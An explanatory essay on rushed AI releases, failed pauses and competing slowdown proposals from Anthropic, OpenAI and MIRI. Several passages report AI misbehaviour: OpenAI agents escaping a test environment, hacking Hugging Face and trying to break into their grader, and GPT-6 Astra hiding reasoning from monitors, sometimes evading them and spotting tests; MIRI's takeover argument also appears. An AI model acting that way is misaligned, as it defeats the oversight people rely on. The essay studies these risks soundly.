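# Rushed deployment and failed pauses in advanced AI development

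## What a race, a rushed release and a pause are

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Rushed deployment and failed pauses are two ways that competition could end badly. In a rushed deployment, a developer trains, uses or releases a model before anyone understands well enough how it behaves. In a failed pause, one or more developers try to slow down, but the attempt covers too little, breaks down, or ends without making things safer. Both concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Pausing was purely theoretical until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each held back part of their own training on safety grounds.

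### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient model to follow, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives dates for some of the steps. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards.)

Work began with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of data. Anthropic used material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Pretraining produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Developers should clean the data and secure the computers that will hold the weights before pretraining starts, but a developer in a hurry can start before finishing either task.

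A newly pretrained model needs further training, called post-training, to become a good assistant. Anthropic post-trained the model to bring its behaviour into line with a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic describes the same sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model. Post-training includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. A well-known weakness of RL is reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

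Some of the tasks also involve running code or reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier RL runs among the company's riskiest work, since they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools. It estimated that a new, wider system would require roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. That is a lot of computing power to give up in a close race, and a developer could easily use less by leaving some runs unmonitored.

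Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, throughout this process. Anthropic tested snapshots of Mythos Preview from various points in training, as well as a "helpful only" version without safeguards, though most of the results in the system card come from the final snapshot. A developer in a hurry may run fewer tests, spend less time on each, or rely on results from an earlier snapshot that differs from the model people will use.

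The next step was internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) before opening an early version to widespread use by staff. This was Anthropic's first such review, and it was short. Internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken a few problematic actions, and that using the model had exposed problems in the company's safety processes.

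Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic added that its safety framework, the company's written rules on which safeguards each level of capability needs, did not require this restriction. A company in more of a hurry, with the same rules and findings, could have released the model more widely.

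A safety check can become less effective even when nobody has rushed. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model that went on to broad release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test that can block a new model's first internal use, and it monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

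### Pause, pacing and halt

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. A developer can pause a pretraining run, RL, its staff's use of a new model, or release to the public. The other activities can continue, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on which one it covers.

For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next frontier model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to give the company time to secure the weights and improve alignment, and customers kept access to all current models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a delay to training, although its title refers to release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced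 AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on general release as a separate step from the pretraining delay. Readers could not tell from the word "pause" alone whether Anthropic had stopped a training run, a product launch or both.

A pause can also apply to only part of a company's work. In August OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models for two weeks but continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's November announcement also included a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model for research on its successors. The wait doesn't restrict any other use of the model.

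Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) popularized the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which describes continuing to train models while developers take adequate time to align and safeguard them and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* defines pacing more narrowly. It includes limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, but excludes pausing releases or holding a finished model back for longer tests, because the company can spend those months building the next one. Under this definition, Anthropic's pretraining delay is a small example of pacing.

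A halt goes further by stopping work on more capable systems indefinitely, until stated conditions hold. Pretraining and RL of stronger models both stop, so there are no stronger models to use or release, but existing models can stay in service. A stricter proposal is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

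### Who is racing, and how close they are

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. By Amodei's estimate, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei used these figures to argue that a six-week delay is substantial. Six weeks is indeed half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

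Delay is also expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

Amodei's numbers are one executive's estimate, and his company has an interest in the subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months. The average is seven months, which is within Amodei's range. This gap is relevant to how much time one government could give up before a rival country's companies caught up. In May 2026 Epoch AI also put open models, whose weights anyone may download, about four months behind closed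 ones. That comparison groups models by access rather than by country, so it is relevant to how soon people can use a new capability without signing an agreement or answering to a developer.

The claim that one country is "seven months behind" another in AI is easy to misread because it can refer to either of two gaps, which scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, so it has to be forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking, and they move in jumps because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

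Epoch AI dates models by public release, which introduces another distortion. This seems to understate the American lead, because American companies often hold their best models internally for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and there is some evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to correct for this, which would make it about nine months, but the size of the correction is a personal estimate.

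It is harder to say how much of China's position depends on the Americans being in front. Epoch AI and Anthropic both describe a much larger gap in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in a single year than MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Yet in its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in model intelligence.

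Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk relies here on estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading US companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. Followers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have already paid to prove. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. It admits that the evidence for the distillation figure is thin, and other estimates vary a good deal.

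### How each failure unfolds

In a rushed deployment, competitive pressure leads a developer to skip or weaken a check, a flaw goes unnoticed, people start using the model, and the flaw does harm. The race contributes to the harm but is distinct from it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in an early typology called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list unsafe development races under hazardous social conditions, separately from deployments in which nobody recognises that a system is misaligned. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise treat race dynamics as an amplifier that makes misuse and misalignment more likely and more severe.

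Blaming an accident on haste requires evidence that time pressure removed or weakened a check, and separate evidence that the check would have caught the flaw. Developers can miss flaws even when they have plenty of time to test. "Use" can also include use before public release, such as testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before the question of releasing them had come up.

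A pause can fail in several ways. It may be partial, as when a developer stops releases but keeps training, or one company stops and its rivals do not. A participant that sees its lead shrinking may resume early. Others may evade the pause by moving work to a stage, company or country that the terms don't cover. Even if everyone complies, chips and methods may accumulate during the pause (an overhang) and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. In each case, the danger that prompted the pause returns, possibly larger. A company that lost ground during the pause would also have a new reason to hurry, so a failed pause could well lead directly to a rushed deployment.

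Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own condition for ending a pause and judged for themselves whether they had done enough. Anthropic planned to end its delay in January but said it might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

### Where people disagree

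In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants him to separate these reasons and say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei thinks it would, he and the advocates of a halt disagree mostly about enforcement. If he doesn't, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely, which a treaty would not settle.

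Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about competition. Amodei accepts that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety effort because the others do. His answer is a race to the top, in which a careful company at the front induces its rivals to copy its practices, though he admits that being at the front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed. He grants that the major developers test their models before release and let outsiders test them, but doubts that a bad result would stop anything. There is now enough evidence to debate whether competition has shortened those tests and whether companies keep promises to stop when stopping would hurt their business, though the evidence can only partly answer these questions.

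The effects of a slowdown are less certain. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models could make an extra year or two very valuable. A common fear is that China would use that time to take the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead by pacing AI development, but probably not all of it, and could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. An agreement would need a way to verify that the other side was complying. Amodei wants an agreement but counts verification among the serious challenges.

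## The case for slowing down: by example, by law or by a halt

The present debate about pausing began in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. No major developer stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. He argued in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

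The Future of Life Institute moved closer to his position in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental work. The signatories wanted a ban on developing it, with no fixed end date, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely.

In July 2026 the companies' own staff published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development would need, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports more than 1,300, from every American frontier company. The counts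 probably differ because people kept signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Their own view is roughly that all three are right but that it is too early to use the option. They want the government to prepare now, through measures that would do little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

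People who want to go further than preparation disagree about who should slow AI development. Amodei long relied on a careful company setting an example and now wants legislation as well. OpenAI's leaders want standards that all developers share. MIRI wants governments to stop the race.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on how societies govern them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can therefore make its own models safer, but its rivals' models could still do enormous harm, so it also has to change how its rivals behave.

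Amodei describes several ways of doing that. A company can publish its safety methods, which lets others adopt them with little effort. It can publish detailed analyses of the risks, which helps the public and governments oversee the whole industry. It can also compete for staff. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When recruits accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

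The mechanism can work even if rivals don't care about safety, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them for lack of a safety practice has a selfish reason to adopt it. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly unseen. He also distinguishes it from a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, which would be another reason to hurry.

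His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he doesn't say which practices rivals copied or how thoroughly. A more public case came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI soon promised the same. The timing fits the race to the top, but the companies were also under heavy political pressure. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

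Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but it gives a company more influence to get others to raise their standards. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has made many mistakes, and has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He believes the record justifies the strategy overall.

In his December 2026 reply, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic induces its rivals to run two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's practices too weak to make that a good trade. He also cites a concession in Amodei's essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If a company in second place can do much of the good, there is less reason to accept the acceleration that comes from being first.

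Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise one of its practices whether or not it mattered to them. The companies they turn down then get a false impression of what recruits want. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. Still, if recruits are partly feigning the preference, a rival might satisfy them by adopting the practice partly for show.

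In his September essay, Amodei says that declining to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Without careful companies at the front, commercial pressure would still push developers toward lower standards, and fewer of them would resist.

The race to the top seems most likely to spread practices that burden a company little compared with the staff and customers they attract. Lost time is a heavier burden. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a company that holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first even if all of them would like a slower race. If she is right, example alone won't produce much of a slowdown.

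### What changed Amodei's mind about speed

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting the whole field to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one. Amodei fears that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

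An outside review provides some support for the claim about speed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic kept much of the evidence private for commercial reasons, as the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI reports.

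His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if safeguards did not improve.

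His September plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted developers to spend the time gained on running their operations better, on alignment, on longer testing, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

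Berkowitz also quotes Amodei's view that democracies slowing down by themselves can give up no more time than their lead over authoritarian states, because projects in China would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei estimates that lead at six to 12 months, but he hoped for "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. One extra year would use up the whole lead even at his highest estimate, and two would exceed it. He would need China to slow down too, or the United States to lengthen its lead, which is one reason he pairs pacing with tighter controls on chip exports.

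### Five principles for a law

By November, Amodei was arguing that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores good practice could endanger the public. He wants a law that makes compliance compulsory, as in aviation and medicines, but only for companies at or near the frontier. His essay of 30 November outlines such a law with five principles.

Amodei begins with risk assessments, which Anthropic has long supported for models on sale. He would now also require one whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, covering the model's alignment, monitoring and security. He reasons that a model can misbehave or be stolen before customers see it. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents, but would share sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators.

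Mowshowitz supports the requirement, especially if independent auditors check the reports, but he doubts that legislators could write one that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. An assessment can reveal a lot if its writers want it to, but readers can only notice when they don't.

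The next principle gives regulators more power. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test frontier models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of human control, and threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, internal use or training. Parekh (2026) notes in the AI industry newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions because he worries about arbitrary and secretive ones.

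Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done voluntarily. The requirement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors work on the premises.

The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei doesn't object to using AI to help develop AI, which is already routine, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He says models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work could continue in the meantime. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine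 the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

If each model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four to six rounds a year, and fewer once training time is included. The rule would therefore prevent a runaway series of improvements over a few days or weeks, which is what Amodei fears most, but it would not limit the size of each improvement. A regulator would also have to define two terms. One is how much better a model must be to count as "significantly more capable", since a developer could otherwise advance in steps too small to trigger the wait. The other is what counts as safety work, because a method that makes a model easier to train well can also make it more capable.

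The last principle is about pacing. In September Amodei considered either limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows the company down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei proposes no values for them, so the wait of 60 to 90 days is the only number among his main limits.

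Parekh thinks commentators have paid too little attention to the combined effect of capability thresholds and the power to block training. An agency with both could stop a company from training a model even if nobody had identified an imminent danger. He calls this close to a licence to train. That seems right, and it makes the plan much stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. A regulator could impose a halt by setting a threshold low enough to cover every new frontier model and safety requirements that nobody could meet.

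Amodei would also keep a role for the states and the courts. He wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies would still be liable in court for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. He would let federal law override the states on ordinary questions such as content labels, but not on frontier safety. Anthropic's lobbying may not fully match the essay. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from the company that became public in October would have overridden state laws.

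### OpenAI's shared limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue that competition between companies drives progress, gives people a choice and prevents a concentration of power. They also accept that countries have a stake in building the most capable systems. But they think everyone shares an interest in keeping people in control of superintelligence, and that this requires common standards.

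One proposal would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Under the second proposal, the test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model does, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

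Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both want safeguards to come before further capability, and both would let development continue once those are in place. But Altman and Brockman's limit on AI capability relative to people goes further than anything in Amodei's five principles. His thresholds would in principle allow any level of capability, as long as safety kept up. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so their limit would apply even to a model with no known flaw.

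They are much less clear about who decides. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They call the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", but describe no body or procedure for answering it. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law, an agency to set thresholds and stop training runs, and states and courts to keep their powers. Parekh sums up the two plans as "Same direction, very different brakes." Altman did give governments a role in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The November essay leaves open whether these standards would be laws or an agreement among companies.

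OpenAI expects more cautious developers to lose ground if there are no common standards. Altman and Brockman cite their own company, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. They see a greater danger in people losing control of their future, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it that way. They don't say what finding would lead them to that choice. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but he doesn't say what would lead it to that belief either. Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident that he would notice.

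### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI thinks these plans all overestimate how much care can achieve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that no developer, however careful, can build a superintelligence safely with methods like today's. They expect that building one this way would lead to human extinction.

The argument starts with how developers make AI. Engineers write the training program, but not the behaviour it produces. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to read the model's goals from them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

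Training also rewards behaviour, so many different goals could lead a model to behave well during it. Those goals might produce different behaviour once the model is more capable and has new options. The paper compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants used technology to make calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy that liking without supplying the energy that made it useful.

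A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could come into conflict with people even if it did not hate them. It could probably get more of whatever it wanted if it had more resources and there were no people who might switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be capable enough to win that conflict.

Finally, they think there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. With AI, they can do this only while the systems are too weak to escape human control. Methods that worked on those systems would then have to work the first time on one strong enough to escape, because an error at that point would be permanent.

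Probably the most important disagreement between MIRI and Amodei is whether lessons from current models will apply to more dangerous ones. Amodei wants extra time because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that researchers can learn something from them, but doubt that what works on a model that cannot take over will keep working on one that can. Another year with today's models is extremely valuable if the lessons carry over, but otherwise it may mainly give researchers unwarranted confidence.

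Recent tests offer some support for MIRI's doubt. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The outside testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe. Results like these make good behaviour in a test less informative. They are not evidence that Astra has hostile goals, and they do not establish that better methods are out of reach. The step from "developers cannot currently verify this" to "everyone would die" depends on the rest of the argument, which has little direct evidence for or against it because nobody has built a superintelligence.

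MIRI's premise that nobody can control a superintelligence also changes the argument about China. Amodei fears a pause would let an authoritarian state build advanced AI first. But if MIRI is right, a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence first, and every government has a selfish reason to stop if the others do too. MIRI therefore wants an international agreement and does not think a halt by one company or country would be enough.

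### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted terms under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that restricted both the scale of AI training and the research that could make training more powerful. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

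The agreement would mainly limit the number of calculations used to train a model. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and any additional training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under supervision. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the model that prompted the 2023 letter, so the cap is roughly one-twentieth of that amount. MIRI would therefore keep any new model below GPT-4, where the letter's signatories wanted to stop.

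A second limit would require anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. A small group could still hide 16 H100s but could not quickly train a forbidden model on them, because at about 40% of their top speed the chips would take roughly five years to perform 10^24 operations.

These limits would become less effective if researchers discovered how to train a better model with fewer operations. So the agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify, including work on more efficient training methods. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because governments would restrict ideas and publications as well as very large computers. It also goes well beyond anything in Amodei's plan, which would reward some of the same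 research if it made models safer.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that further AI progress could weaken it and acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Frontier models have advanced a long way since then, and a halt today would leave those stronger models in service. The agreement would last until AI could be developed without the dangers that justified it, which could take decades.

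Some American politicians want a narrower ban. Representative Ro Khanna said that Amodei's September essay "doesn't go nearly far enough" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Khanna wants to outlaw recursive self-improvement, whereas Amodei would let a new model help to build the next after a wait of two or three months. (Khanna wrote "pause" in his post but calls for a ban in his video.) He also wants to make companies liable under civil and criminal law. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligence, responded to the November essay by saying that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Khanna and Casar are closer to MIRI than to Amodei on what the law should forbid, but a national ban would not include the international coalition that MIRI considers essential.

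MIRI predicts that if governments reject a halt, some developer will eventually build a superintelligence and everyone will die, whichever company or country builds it first. This forecast has no date, unlike Amodei's forecast about botnets, part of which people will be able to judge by late 2027. Years without a catastrophe would not refute MIRI's forecast, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect weaker systems to seem manageable until one is strong enough to escape control. Their claim is therefore unusually hard to test, but if they are right that there is only one attempt, waiting for clearer evidence would be fatal.

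## The case against slowing down

Some opponents of a slowdown see risks in AI. President Donald Trump, the most powerful opponent, says it has "some bad elements" but worries more about losing to China.

### A rival would get there first

The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he accepted that some regulation might be necessary, did not say which, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

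The administration's policy mostly fits these remarks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in 2025, and that a June 2026 order lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. But that same month, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the United States has no AI safety law.

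Trump restated his position on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen, but reports of his words differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave room for strict American rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, which would rule them out. His administration is willing to slow AI development in China, but not in America. Days before he spoke, it had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in several countries.

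Others apply the same argument to a formal ban. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that if the United States alone stopped work on superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban. Chinese companies are also releasing models quickly. Ten of them launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV.

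Amodei shares much of this fear. In January he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). But he concludes that the United States should use some of its lead to work on safety, and protect that lead with chip controls and better defences against the theft and distillation of models. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chip controls may hold China back, but they give Beijing no new reason to fear losing control of its own AI, the fear that would make it want to stop.

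How far a slowdown would set America back is partly an empirical question. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America's tenfold advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one to two years, and concluded that safety rules would have too little effect to matter. That estimate is more reassuring about testing requirements than about a pause of many months. ChinaTalk adds that delaying releases might not shrink the lead at all. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

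### How a race can defeat its winner

Even a country that could win the race might regret entering it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start *The Manhattan Trap* by granting two beliefs that make a race attractive. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect racing to be extremely dangerous.

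If China thought that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It could also steal the model and keep pace. Preventing the theft would make an attack more tempting, so secrecy gives the United States little protection.

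Even if countries avoided war, an AI system that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. To get so far ahead of every other country's AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, and the United States might lose the democracy it was trying to defend, even after beating China.

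Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the simplest danger, that the United States could lose. They also think a race would make it harder to judge who was stronger, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles by satellite. Two countries might then go to war, each expecting to win. But Rendall and his co-authors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that fear of a rival's AI would cause an attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it.

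Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence now. They don't see the secrecy or tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Wu's roadmap is evidence against their view, but it describes a company's ambitions rather than government policy, and a company can launch many models without trying to build a superintelligence first.

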